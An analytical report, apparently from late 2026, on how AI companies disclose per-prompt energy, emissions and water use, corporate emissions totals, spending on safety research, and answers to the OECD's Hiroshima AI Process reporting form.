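Google's researchers also reported that emissions per prompt had fallen 44-fold in twelve months. Most of this came from a 33-fold fall in electricity per prompt, and the rest from lower emissions per unit of electricity and per unit of hardware. These very large gains are per prompt, and Google did not publish the number of prompts it handles, so nobody outside the company can work out the total. Google's overall emissions could have risen over the same period if people used Gemini much more or the company added AI to more products.

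The median also doesn't show how much energy the most demanding uses take. Half of all text prompts use more than 0.24 watt-hours, and some may use far more. The figure excludes image and video generation, and it is a poor guide to the energy use of AI agents, which can work on one task for hours and call a model thousands of times. Google chose the median because a few very long prompts would otherwise distort the result. This makes sense for describing a typical user's experience, but estimating total energy use requires the mean.

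In July 2025, Mistral instead published a life-cycle study of its model Mistral Large 2, carried out with the consultancy Carbone 4 and the French environment agency, ADEME. Such a study covers every stage of a product's life, including the manufacture of the equipment it needs. Training the model and running it for 18 months produced 20,400 tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent.

Mistral also reported that one 400-token answer from its assistant, Le Chat, about a page of text, caused 1.14 grams of emissions and used 45 millilitres of water. It also used up minerals and metals equivalent to 0.16 milligrams of antimony, the standard reference for this kind of depletion. Google reported nothing comparable on minerals, although chips need scarce metals.

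Mistral has published the broadest environmental figures for a single model, but it has never filed a report under the G7's Hiroshima scheme, so a reader who relies on those reports would miss them.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in a June 2025 blog post that the average ChatGPT query uses about 0.34 watt-hours of electricity and 0.000085 gallons (0.32 millilitres) of water. He didn't explain how OpenAI had calculated either number or what counts as an average query, so outsiders can't check them.

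| | Google | Mistral | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit | Median text prompt to the Gemini app | 400-token answer from Le Chat | "Average" ChatGPT query |
| Electricity | 0.24 Wh | Not reported | 0.34 Wh |
| Emissions | 0.03 g | 1.14 g | Not reported |
| Water | 0.26 ml | 45 ml | 0.32 ml |
| Explanation of method | Full paper | Summary of a life-cycle study | None |

Mistral's emissions figure is 38 times Google's, and its water figure is more than 170 times as high, but the figures are not directly comparable. The companies used different models on different hardware. Mistral fixed the length of the answer at 400 tokens, while the length of Google's median exchange is unknown. Google counted only the water consumed at its data centres, whereas a life-cycle study such as Mistral's also includes water used in generating electricity and making chips. OpenAI's and Google's figures are much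 closer, but OpenAI reported an average and Google a median, and a few demanding queries can raise an average well above the median.

News coverage adds to the confusion. In October 2026, Marketplace reported in a headline that a simple AI query uses a bottle of water to cool the servers. If the bottle holds half a litre, that is nearly 2,000 times Google's figure.

### One prompt, several footprints

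Much of this disagreement arises because figures have different measurement boundaries, meaning they include different equipment, activities and life stages. Widening the boundary for Google's median prompt one step at a time shows the effect.

The other choice is how to convert electricity into emissions. Under *location-based* accounting, a company uses the average emissions of the local grid that supplies its data centre. Under *market-based* accounting, it uses the emissions of the power it has contracted to buy. A company can therefore report very low market-based emissions for a data centre on a mostly gas-powered grid if it has paid for enough wind power elsewhere. Google used the market-based method, and its average for 2024 was 94 grams per kilowatt-hour. The location-based column below assumes 350 grams, close to the average for the United States.

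| What the figure includes | Electricity | Market-based emissions | Location-based emissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active AI chips | 0.14 Wh | 0.013 g | 0.049 g |
| Plus other processors and memory | 0.20 Wh | 0.019 g | 0.070 g |
| Plus idle machines | 0.22 Wh | 0.021 g | 0.077 g |
| Plus cooling and power losses | 0.24 Wh | 0.023 g | 0.084 g |
| Plus hardware manufacture | 0.24 Wh | 0.033 g | 0.094 g |

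The last row adds about 0.01 grams, which Google attributes mostly to making the equipment. The result for the same prompt rises about sevenfold, from 0.013 grams at the top left of the emissions columns to 0.094 grams at the bottom right. A company could publish either number and accurately call it the emissions of a prompt.

In this example, the accounting method affects the figure more than the boundary does. Including sources such as idle machines, cooling and manufacture increases the market-based figure about two and a half times, while switching to location-based accounting nearly quadruples the electricity part. A company with large contracts for clean power therefore has a reason to prefer the market-based method. It can also argue that the contracts pay for new wind and solar plants, and that ignoring them would remove the incentive to do this. The Greenhouse Gas Protocol, the accounting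 standard most large companies follow, requires both figures in company totals. Google gives only the market-based figure for a prompt.

The table excludes training because Google left it out. Including it would require dividing the one-off emissions from training by the number of prompts the model will ever answer. If training a model released 20,000 tonnes, close to Mistral's combined total for training and use, it would add 0.02 grams per prompt over a trillion prompts, or 0.2 grams over 100 billion. The larger figure is more than everything else in the table combined. Developers replace models often and rarely publish how many prompts each one handled, so outsiders can't tell which figure is more realistic.

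Electricity use is the safest basis for comparison because it doesn't depend on contracts or local grids. Google's researchers call energy per prompt the measure most directly comparable between models. Two companies would still have to agree on which machines to include and on the length and type of prompt.

In *Measuring what matters* (2025), the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, reviewed academic papers, company initiatives and tracking tools, and found the same problem across the wider field. The report describes substantial inconsistencies in how people measure and report the different stages of AI's life cycle, and widespread use of indirect estimates for energy consumption.

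### Company totals

Large technology companies also publish yearly emissions totals for the whole business, which show the effect of the AI build-out more clearly than figures per prompt. They divide these emissions into three groups. Scope 1 covers fuel the companies burn themselves, for example in backup generators. Scope 2 covers the electricity they buy, and Scope 3 covers everything else in the supply chain, including constructing buildings and manufacturing chips.

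Microsoft's latest report, published in July 2026, covers its 2025 financial year. The foreword, *Responsibly building the AI future* (2026), acknowledges that AI is increasing demand for energy and water. Microsoft's emissions rose 25 per cent in a year, according to ESG Today's *Microsoft’s Carbon Footprint Jumps 25% as AI Buildout Challenges Climate Goals*, and its electricity use rose 24 per cent.

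Part of the rise in reported emissions came from a change in accounting. Companies can report lower market-based emissions by buying renewable energy certificates without buying the renewable power itself. Each certificate records that a plant generated one megawatt-hour of renewable power. If the plant would have run anyway, the purchase adds no clean power to the grid. Microsoft stopped using such certificates in its Scope 2 figures, which raised its reported emissions. A rival that kept buying them would report lower emissions, even if both companies drew the same amount of electricity from the same grids.

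Microsoft also published its electricity and water use by location for the first time, Changemakr Asia reported. Its data centre in Boydton, Virginia, used the most electricity, at more than 3 million megawatt-hours, or about 8 per cent of the company's total. People who live near a data centre can use this information to judge its demands on the local grid, which they could not do with a per-prompt figure.

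But neither the total nor the figures by location separate AI from Microsoft's other services. The same building may be used to train a language model, store office documents and run a customer's website. Masanet told Marketplace that most or all environmental reports from the technology industry don't report AI separately. *The Global Landscape of Environmental AI Regulation* (2026), a review of eleven jurisdictions, found that environmental rules also apply mostly to facilities and seldom to individual models. Its proposals include mandatory disclosure of the energy each model uses in operation and of where the computing takes place.

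OpenAI and Anthropic had published no emissions totals by August 2026, according to *AI giants are quiet on climate in sign of post-ESG Wall Street* (Raimonde and Maxwell, 2026). Neither had issued a sustainability report or set a net-zero goal, although Anthropic had joined Frontier, a coalition that pays for carbon removal. Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Meta all report emissions and have net-zero goals, but their emissions are rising because of data centres. A reader who relied on published totals alone would therefore see rising emissions only at the companies that disclose them.

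OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from other companies, including Microsoft, Amazon and SpaceX. Raimonde and Maxwell explain that the two developers could classify emissions from rented machines as supply-chain emissions, which fall under Scope 3. That choice became more important in November 2026, the month in which California had required large companies to report their Scope 1 and 2 emissions. Mirza (2026) reported in *What’s next for California’s climate laws following an appeals court split decision* that a federal appeals court had let this requirement stand but blocked the one for Scope 3. An AI developer that treats rented computing as Scope 3 could therefore comply with the law and still leave out most of its emissions.

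Such a classification could hide emissions from powering the machines Anthropic rents at SpaceX's Colossus data centres near Memphis. Gas turbines power the site, and some lacked clean air permits in August 2026. Running Claude causes some of the site's emissions, whichever company reports them. An industry total would count these emissions twice if both companies report them, and omit them if each leaves the reporting to the other.

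Anthropic has been more open about its plans for power than about its emissions. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported in February that the company had promised to cover costs that its data centres would otherwise pass on to other electricity customers, and to seek new power sources to match its needs. Anthropic also said it would invest in systems that cut a data centre's consumption when grid demand is high. These pledges protect households from higher bills and may prevent power shortages, but they don't commit Anthropic to clean power. Worland (2026), in *The Climate Question Hanging Over Anthropic’s IPO*, reported in November that the company was relying on gas for its planned data centres.

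Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) sets out five goals by which the company judges its own progress. They cover technical safety, safety practice backed by law, democracy and global stability, prosperity, and the sharing of AI's benefits. None of the five headings mentions the environment. Yoder (2026), in *Even the 'good guys' of AI are locking in fossil fuels*, questioned why a company that presents itself as a safe developer of AI excludes its own effect on the climate from its idea of safety. The question has some merit, because the G7 code that Anthropic signed up to also covers climate impacts.

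### How common disclosure is

Google and Mistral are unusual in publishing figures for individual models or prompts. *Misinformation by Omission*, a 2025 paper by Sasha Luccioni and colleagues, examined how often developers release environmental data with their models. It sorted models by whether their developers had published energy or emissions data, released enough information (such as the model itself) for outsiders to make an estimate, or published nothing useful.

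Direct disclosure peaked in 2022 at about one in ten notable models, then declined as companies became more secretive about their commercial systems. In May 2025, models with no environmental disclosure handled 84 per cent of the tokens processed through OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many models. Models with indirect information handled 14 per cent, and those with direct disclosure handled 2 per cent.

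Measuring by use was a good choice, because a count of models gives a small research project the same weight as a system with millions of users. But OpenRouter's customers are mostly software developers, and most people reach ChatGPT or Gemini through the companies' own apps, so the percentages may not hold for AI use as a whole. The percentages also predate the papers by Google and Mistral. Counting Gemini as a model with some direct disclosure would considerably raise the share of use in that category, but Google's single figure for a median prompt is much less informative than energy data for each model.

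Disclosure remained patchy in 2026. Cohere had published no energy or water data by March, and SpaceX's AI business had disclosed almost nothing about its emissions when the company went public. Luccioni, who now works at the Sustainable AI Group, told Raimonde and Maxwell that businesses want to consider the environment when choosing AI systems but are "flying blind". Her group estimates the footprint of closed models from open ones that it can run itself. This is a sensible substitute, but it depends on the closed and open models being similar in size and design, which an outsider can't confirm.

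### Why companies withhold figures

Companies and their advisers point first to the lack of an agreed method. Maura Hodge, who leads US sustainability work at the accounting firm KPMG, told Raimonde and Maxwell that there is no standard way to measure emissions from training a model or making AI hardware. This is a real problem because, as the worked example shows, a company that includes more in its figure will look worse than one that includes less. But it is a better reason to explain a figure than to withhold it. Google, for example, published results for the same prompt under two methods, and readers can see what each includes.

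OpenAI and Anthropic have a second reason because they rely on rented data centres, where the building's owner reads the electricity meter. OpenAI told Raimonde and Maxwell that it was coordinating with its data centre partners before the California deadline. Anthropic said it was working with Watershed, a carbon accounting company, to measure its whole footprint. Both were also hiring staff for this work. These replies suggest that the companies can obtain at least some of the data. A tenant that pays billions for computing is also well placed to demand meter readings in its contracts.

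Many AI companies also guard environmental information like a trade secret, according to Marketplace's *California tries to track AI's environmental impact* (2026). This has some commercial logic, because electricity is a major cost of running a model, and a rival who knew the energy per prompt could estimate the model's size and the company's profit margin. The argument is much weaker for a yearly total across all products, which would reveal little about any one model. Google has also disclosed energy per prompt without giving the size of Gemini.

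Todd Cort, who teaches sustainability at Yale, gave Raimonde and Maxwell a simpler explanation. If the law doesn't require disclosure and shareholders don't ask for it, a company has little reason to draw attention to the risk. American investors have shown less interest in environmental reporting since the early 2020s, and US regulators have moved to abandon climate disclosure rules. European investors have kept asking for disclosure, according to Kristin Hull of Nia Impact Capital, a Californian investment firm.

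Critics reply that the effects reach well beyond shareholders. In June 2026 António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, urged the industry to disclose all its use of energy, water and land. Mary Nichols, a former head of California's air quality regulator, told Marketplace that communities need to know what data centres use before they can decide the terms on which to accept them. She also hopes disclosure will push companies to cut their emissions. For these communities, totals and figures by location are more useful than figures per prompt, because the effect on a town's water supply depends on how much the whole data centre uses.

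## Can spending on safety research be measured and compared?

A company's figure for spending on safety research, like its figure for the energy used by a prompt, depends on what it includes. The safety figure is harder to produce because energy has a standard unit, while companies do not agree on what counts as safety research. Their accounts are little help because they usually report research and development as a single sum. Much safety work also improves the product, and the largest cost may be computing power, which safety researchers share with the rest of the company.

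### Where safety research begins and ends

Statisticians who measure research and development (R&D) usually start from the OECD's Frascati Manual. The 2015 edition defines R&D as creative and systematic work to increase the stock of knowledge and to devise new applications of it. To count as R&D, an activity must aim at new findings, rest on original ideas, have an uncertain outcome, follow a plan and a budget, and lead to results that others could reproduce or use.

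A study of how a language model represents false statements meets all five of the OECD's criteria for R&D. Testing before release is harder to classify. Creating a test of whether a model could help someone make a dangerous virus is research, but running that test on each new model is closer to routine testing, which the OECD excludes. The OECD draws a similar line for medicines. Trials before approval can count as R&D, while trials after approval count only if they bring a further scientific or technological advance.

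Monitoring falls outside the definition for the same reason. Anthropic runs a system that checks what AI agents are about to do and can block dangerous actions. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report on figures Anthropic released that September, says that in August the company analysed more than a billion agent decisions, of which the system had blocked about 0.002 per cent. A separate system reviews finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week, and the 50 or so most urgent go to human reviewers. Designing these systems was research, but running them every day is not, even though it may prevent more harm than many papers do.

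To measure safety R&D separately, statisticians would have to classify R&D by its purpose. The OECD already classifies research by objective, such as health, energy or defence, mainly for government budgets. A safety objective could cover R&D whose main purpose is to make AI systems less likely to cause harm.

That definition is hard to apply when a project has two purposes. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers and the developer trains the model to give the kind they prefer. Safety researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind did much of the early work on the method, which later helped make ChatGPT good enough to sell. Research on finding software flaws is just as hard to classify. Anthropic reports that people defending computer systems used Claude to find more than 33,000 serious flaws in widely used software. The same ability is also a product feature and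 would be useful to attackers.

When a project serves both safety and other purposes, a company could count its full cost under the main purpose, but its managers would decide which purpose that was. The company could instead split the cost, though any split would be a guess. In theory, the best test is whether the company would have done the work without any concern for safety, but outsiders can't check the answer and people inside the company may not know it.

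*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), a proposal for verifying a slowdown in AI development, uses a stricter rule. It counts any work that improves a model's capabilities as capabilities research, even if the work also improves safety. This leaves companies less room to relabel ordinary development as safety research, but it also excludes much real safety work from the count. Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is hard to give and that there are many edge cases.

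### One company, three safety shares

Suppose an invented developer, Larchfield, spends $2,000 million a year on R&D, divided as follows.

| Activity | Spending |
|---|---|
| Studying how models work inside and whether they deceive people | $60m |
| Developing tests for dangerous abilities | $50m |
| Training models to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests | $240m |
| Making answers more accurate and systems more reliable | $150m |
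| All other R&D, mostly on more capable models | $1,500m |

If Larchfield counts only work with no obvious commercial use, its safety research costs $60 million, or 3 per cent of R&D. If it counts all work whose main purpose is to reduce harm, it adds the tests, for a total of $110 million, or 5.5 per cent. If it counts all work that makes its systems less likely to cause harm, it can also include the training and the reliability work, for a total of $500 million, or 25 per cent.

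Larchfield could defend any of these figures. The broadest figure fits the OECD's first questionnaire best, because the list in question 6a included robustness and trustworthiness. The percentage also depends on which costs the total includes. If Larchfield's costs come to $4,000 million once it includes serving customers, the $60 million is only 1.5 per cent.

The definition of safety research can even determine whether spending appears to rise or fall. Suppose that the next year Larchfield halves its spending on interpretability and deception research to $30 million, raises spending on behaviour training by half to $360 million, and keeps its other spending the same. Safety's share falls from 3 to 1.4 per cent under the narrow definition but rises from 25 to 28 per cent under the broad one, so the company could truthfully report that it spent more on safety.

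### Money

Published accounts don't show spending on safety research separately. Alphabet, Google's parent company, reported $49.3 billion of R&D spending for 2024 as a single figure covering search, phones, self-driving cars and AI. From the 2027 financial year, US accounting rules will require public companies to break their expenses down further, but by type of expense, such as staff pay and depreciation, not by purpose.

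Anthropic's costs became public when it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on 26 October. US regulators require this document before a company can sell shares on the stock market. By late November, *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) described Anthropic as a public company worth $1 trillion.

Anthropic's largest cost is computing. Dina (2026), in *'We must pay Google the difference'*, relayed figures that Reuters had seen in a draft of the filing. Operating expenses in 2025 were $12.65 billion, including $7.33 billion for compute and infrastructure, three times as much as in 2024. Compute and infrastructure cost $8.945 billion in the first half of 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Revenue and the operating loss for those six months imply total operating costs of about $17 billion,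 so computing was a little over half.

These sums include more than research spending. Subtracting Anthropic's 2025 operating expenses from that year's revenue of nearly $4.6 billion gives the company's reported operating loss, so the expenses must include the cost of answering customers' prompts. The same machines can train models, serve customers and run safety experiments at different times.

OpenAI's accounts for 2025 leaked, and Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives costs of $34 billion and revenue of $13.07 billion. Close to half of the costs went to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing. That share helps readers judge how far OpenAI depends on one company, but the payments could be for research or for running ChatGPT.

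Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the AI industry, has separated research computing from the rest at three developers. It used press reports for Anthropic and, for the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, the detailed documents they published when they went public in January 2026.

| | Period | Total costs | R&D computing | Share of costs | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2025 | $9,700m | $4,100m | 42% | Up to $2,900m, including other costs |
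| MiniMax | January to September 2025 | $314m | $142m | 45% | $48m |
| Z.ai | January to June 2025 | $312m | $183m | 59% | $72m |

The Anthropic row shows how uncertain such estimates are. The total in the draft filing was $12.65 billion, 30 per cent higher than Epoch AI's estimate. Accounting may explain part of the gap, because Epoch AI worked from a projected loss that excludes depreciation. None of the rows separates safety from other research, but they show that a safety budget means little unless it includes computing.

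Spending figures can mislead even when a company defines safety clearly, because the same research can cost different amounts. Google, which designs its own chips, may pay less for an experiment than a company that rents chips. Spending would also fall if chips became cheaper and rise if researchers' pay went up, even if the amount of research stayed the same.

The intended reader also affects what a company emphasises. Spending on safety helps a company's case in a Hiroshima report but counts as a cost in a share prospectus. Mowshowitz (2026), a writer on AI, argues in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the filing, that Anthropic plays down both the dangers of AI and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. Anthropic does tell investors on the cover that it must balance their financial interests against its public benefit purpose. Even so, these different incentives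 are a reason to distrust any safety total that a company prepares for a single audience, because it could define safety spending broadly for governments and narrowly for shareholders.

### Staff

Comparing staff numbers instead of spending avoids distortions from differences in pay and prices. The OECD's manual recommends full-time equivalents, so an engineer who spends half of her time on research counts as half a researcher. A company could count its safety researchers the same way if its staff recorded how they divided their time.

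Outsiders mostly learn about safety staffing when people leave. Fortune (2024) reported in August that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, believed resignations had decimated the company's group working on the safety of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that could match people at most intellectual work. The magazine named eight people who had left, including the co-founder John Schulman. Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's Superalignment team, had resigned in May.

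Ten named departures, several of them senior, are a serious loss for a specialised group. But a count of departures doesn't show how many people remained or how many OpenAI hired afterwards. Leike and Schulman both moved to Anthropic, so some of OpenAI's loss was a gain for safety research at a competitor.

Reorganisations also make safety research hard to measure. A company that breaks up a safety team and moves its members into product groups can report no safety staff even though the same people are doing the same work. It can also say that safety is now everyone's job when the research has stopped. Readers can't distinguish these cases from headcount alone.

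The number of researchers is also becoming a less informative measure because AI systems now do part of the research. IT之家 reported Anthropic's estimate that Claude led about 26 per cent of the company's AI R&D work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. Ten researchers who direct many AI agents may now run more experiments than a much larger team did in 2024. How much they can do increasingly depends on how much computing power they get.

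### Computing power

OpenAI made the best-known promise of computing power for safety research in July 2023. It announced the Superalignment team, set up to work out how to control AI systems much more intelligent than people, and pledged to devote 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then to the problem over the next four years. OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024 after its leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned.

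About half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that OpenAI never kept the promise. They said OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down the team's requests for graphics processors, the chips that train and run AI models, and that the team's total computing budget never came close to 20 per cent. A later *New Yorker* investigation put the team's share at 1 to 2 per cent, according to *Sam Altman promised billions for AI safety. Here’s what OpenAI actually spent*, a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers.

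The pledge was also badly defined. Quartz reported that, according to one person, OpenAI had never settled whether it meant 20 per cent in each of the four years or 5 per cent a year. The phrase "secured to date" matters even more, because it ties the pledge to OpenAI's computing power in July 2023, when the company was about to grow very fast. If OpenAI had 100 units of computing power in the first year and tripled that amount every year, for a total of 4,000 units over the four years, the possible readings would give very different amounts.

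| Reading of the pledge | Units over four years | Share of all computing |
|---|---|---|
| 20% of everything, as it grows | 800 | 20% |
| 20% of the 2023 amount, every year | 80 | 2% |
| 5% of the 2023 amount, every year | 20 | 0.5% |

Many people took the pledge to mean the top row, although its wording doesn't support that. The reading in the bottom row gives one-fortieth as much computing power. Even that reading required 5 per cent of the 2023 amount in the first year, so a share of 1 to 2 per cent would have fallen short unless OpenAI's computing power had grown at least two and a half times within months. OpenAI may have planned to deliver most of the computing power later, but it closed the team before doing so.

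In a letter to US senators in the summer of 2024, OpenAI described the pledge as a multi-year commitment to AI safety and said it had always covered work across the company. On that account, closing the team did not break the pledge. But "safety efforts" across a company can include the kind of behaviour training that raised Larchfield's figure from 5.5 to 25 per cent, so OpenAI could meet the pledge, read this way, without giving alignment research any more computing power.

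EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that Anthropic has since published an estimate of its actual use. Safety work took about 6 per cent of the company's AI R&D computing between 13 and 20 July 2026, and AI-driven research took about 12 per cent. This is more useful than OpenAI's pledge, which gave neither a date nor the total it was a share of.

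Because the share covers only one week, a large training run that started or finished that week could change it considerably. Anthropic also cautioned that the share does not represent its overall safety effort, because safety research often needs much less computing than training a frontier model. For example, a researcher may spend months studying the inner workings of a small model and use very little computing, while one training run for a new product occupies thousands of chips.

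The 6 per cent share gives a rough idea of the money involved. Epoch AI's figures imply that research took about 60 per cent of Anthropic's computing costs in 2025, and the proportion may have fallen since then as sales grew. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026. If research took between 40 and 60 per cent of that, 6 per cent of the research spending is between $215 million and $320 million for the six months, before salaries. The estimate is crude because it applies the share from one week in July to the half-year before it and treats all infrastructure spending as computing costs.

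Anthropic presents the measure as one other developers could adopt. In *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and monitor figures like these.

Dean and Larsen describe how a company could regularly disclose how it uses its computing power. The company would log every job on its chips, including who started it and which model and data it used. It would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, then use AI and human judgement to sort the jobs by purpose. It would publish the results about every two weeks, with an estimate of the error. In their hypothetical example, 64 per cent of computing goes to capabilities research and 4 per cent to research with minimal effect on capabilities. Another 4 per cent runs classifiers that detect misuse, which would count as safety spending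 but not as safety research.

They think extra auditing measures could hold the error to about 6 per cent, even if a company were trying to cheat. That is accurate enough for their purpose of checking whether a company has cut capabilities research from about two-thirds of its computing to a fifth. But if the error is 6 percentage points of all computing, it would be as large as the whole safety share Anthropic reported. Their category of research with minimal effect on capabilities is also broader than safety, since it could include a study of how people use chatbots at work.

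### Published papers

Anyone can count a company's published papers without its help. Delaney, Guest and Williams did this in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), a study for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, an American think tank. They found 80 papers on preventing large-scale misuse or accidents that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, and sorted them into nine approaches.

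The breakdown by topic is the most useful part of their study because it can help a charity or government decide where to put its money, which a total for all safety research can't. They identified three areas with few or no papers where they also expected companies to have little commercial reason to do more: multi-agent safety (the risks that arise when several AI systems interact), deliberately building small misaligned models to study them, and designing systems to be safe from the start.

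More recent totals come from the companies and use much looser definitions. Google's April 2025 Hiroshima report gives a total of more than 300 papers on responsible AI, nearly four times the number Delaney, Guest and Williams found at three companies combined. Growth probably explains little of the difference, because responsible AI includes subjects such as fairness and privacy, which their definition mostly left out. Google also did not say which years its total covered.

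Paper counts also measure how much a company publishes, not how useful its research is. One team can split a single result into three papers, while another spends two years on a method that its company uses every day but never publishes. Some secrecy is justified, because a detailed account of how to get past a model's safeguards would help the people the safeguards are meant to stop. But a paper count can't be used to tell whether a company stopped publishing for this reason or for commercial ones. Joint papers can also be counted more than once, because each company can claim the whole paper even if it contributed only one of the twenty authors.

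### Grants to outside researchers

Even grants, which ought to be the easiest spending to measure because an outside recipient gets the money, are difficult. Only part of the AI Safety Fund, a pool of more than $10 million dating from late 2023, is company money. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund* page, the money came from Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, along with Jaan Tallinn, an Estonian investor who funds work on AI risk, and three philanthropic organisations: the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation and Schmidt Sciences.

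The fund has made two rounds of grants. In its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, the Forum said it had chosen the new projects from over 100 proposals. This suggests that many more researchers wanted the money than could get it, but it doesn't show how many of the rejected proposals were good.

Some of the results are public. The Frontier Model Forum's *Latest from the FMF* reports that the fund supported the Virology Capabilities Test, developed with the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. The test addresses whether advanced models could help someone carry out dangerous work with viruses. This research is useful to both developers and regulators, and readers can judge it without knowing how much it cost.

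The Meridian Institute, an independent non-profit, ran the fund until June 2025, when the institute announced that it would close. The Forum, whose members build the models that the grantees study, has managed the fund directly since then. The Forum may choose projects just as well, but the grants are now less independent of the industry than they were in 2023, and the dollar total doesn't reflect that.

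The fund is small compared with the spending of the companies behind it. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic alone spent $10 million on compute and infrastructure about every five hours, on average. The grants still have value, because $100,000 can pay for a year of a young researcher's work. But they are so small relative to company spending that a company's outside grants are a poor proxy for its whole safety effort.

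The Alignment Project, to which OpenAI contributed, is larger, but its £27 million includes money from other supporters. In-kind support is even harder to add up, because companies usually value computing credits at the price a customer would pay rather than what they cost to provide. Credits with a list price of $1 million may cost the company far less, especially if the machines would otherwise have been idle.

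### The case for and against disclosing spending

Spending is an input, and a company can spend a great deal on safety without becoming safer. It may choose the wrong problems, or its product teams may ignore the findings. The first goal in Anthropic's Public Benefit Report is an outcome, that the technical problems of AI safety "are solved", and the amount spent cannot show whether that has happened. High spending could be a bad sign if a company's models have become harder to control and need more work to keep them acceptable.

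Publishing a figure also creates pressure to improve it, and the easiest way is to relabel other work as safety research. Dean and Larsen list misclassifying capabilities work among the attacks that worry them most, and they note that it can happen without anyone deliberately lying. For example, a manager who knows that the board wants a higher safety share will tend to think of a mixed project as safety work.

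These objections are strong reasons not to rank companies by what they spend, but weaker reasons to publish nothing. OpenAI received credit for its 20 per cent pledge for almost a year, and the public learned of the shortfall only because people close to the team spoke to journalists. If OpenAI had published the team's share of computing every quarter, outsiders would have seen the shortfall while the team still existed and there was time to correct it.

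A company's safety spending figure can help track that company over time even if it can't be compared with another company's. If Anthropic measures its 6 per cent again in the same way over a longer period, a fall to 2 per cent would need explaining, whatever its definition leaves out. Publishing a percentage also does little commercial harm, because a competitor could learn something from Anthropic's total research budget but not much from the fraction that goes to safety.

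To guard against relabelling, Dean and Larsen suggest that a company describe, alongside its totals, perhaps 30 of the projects it classed as not advancing capabilities. The projects would be drawn at random, with those using more computing more likely to be chosen. The same method could work for safety research. If the 30 included a tool for writing better prompts, readers could suspect that other projects had been misclassified too.

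## How far can one company's report be compared with another's?

The Hiroshima reports contain few figures, so comparing two companies mostly means comparing their written descriptions. The International Accounting Standards Board, which sets the rules for company accounts in much of the world, treats information as comparable when like things look alike and different things look different. By that standard, a reporting form can fail by making companies with the same practices look different or companies with different practices look the same.

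The Board also warns against confusing comparability with uniformity. If every company has to report in the same categories, unlike things can end up looking alike. Consistency, which means using the same method for the same item across companies or from year to year, helps to make information comparable but does not guarantee it.

The first-round reports contain failures of both kinds. Anthropic and Google both signed an agreement among members of the Frontier Model Forum to share information about threats and vulnerabilities. The OECD asks in question 4f whether a company shares information about incidents with others, and Anthropic describes the agreement in its answer. Google describes it under questions 3b and 4e instead, and answers 4f with links to its blog and a page on service outages. A reader who compared only the answers to 4f would conclude that Google had not signed.

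Question 1d, in which the OECD asks whether companies use incident reports to help identify risks, produced the opposite problem. OpenAI and Anthropic both answered "yes" without adding anything. They could have given the same answer even if one had a team that studied every report it received and the other looked through a public database now and then.

### Twenty-four reports on one form

The fullest study of this problem is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (HAIP stands for the Hiroshima AI Process), which Bogen, Kerry and colleagues (2026) wrote for the Brookings Institution and the Center for Democracy and Technology, an American digital rights non-profit. They read the 24 reports that were online by late November 2025, all of the first round except one that the Indian IT company Infosys filed in December. They also collected 110 survey responses and interviewed people who had helped design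 the framework, members of civil society groups, and staff at large developers and deployers.

The study's counts of the reports are its strongest evidence, because anyone can repeat them. Its survey is weaker, because the researchers recruited respondents through LinkedIn, mailing lists and Slack channels, and about half of the respondents knew of the framework but not in detail. Google, Microsoft and Amazon donate to Brookings, and one of the study's authors had moved to Amazon's cloud business by the time it was published. These ties don't seem to have softened the findings, which are critical of the large developers.

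The reports ran from 9 to 60 pages, and half had 17 or fewer, according to page counts in an appendix by Bogen and colleagues. All nine Japanese reports had 18 pages or fewer, while the seven American ones averaged 28. Length is a poor guide to how much a company does. TELUS Digital, a Canadian technology services firm, filed the second-longest report, at 43 pages, although it marked several sections as not applicable because it does not deploy advanced AI systems. MGOIT, a Romanian firm with fewer than ten employees, wrote 22 pages, while Anthropic wrote 10.

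Differences in report length make omissions hard to interpret. If Microsoft leaves a practice out of its 60-page report, it may well not have the practice, but the same omission from Anthropic's 10-page report means very little.

About a third of the reports relied heavily on links to outside pages. Some companies used links to add detail to their answers, which does no harm. Others gave links instead of answers, so two careful readers could count different amounts of the linked website and reach different conclusions about the same company. The linked text can also change, as Anthropic's has since the company filed its answers.

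Larger firms tended to use more links because they had more public documents to link to. Bogen and colleagues note that companies under intense public scrutiny may put less detail in the form than smaller firms do, despite having plenty of staff to write detailed answers. They suggest that these companies prefer to manage what they disclose through their own documents. Convenience is probably another reason.

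About a third of the reports also answered some questions by referring to the company's own earlier answers. This is understandable where the OECD's questions overlap, as 6a and 6c do, but it means that a reader can't directly compare companies' answers to the same question. A wrong reference can also leave a question unanswered, as happened with OpenAI's response to 6c.

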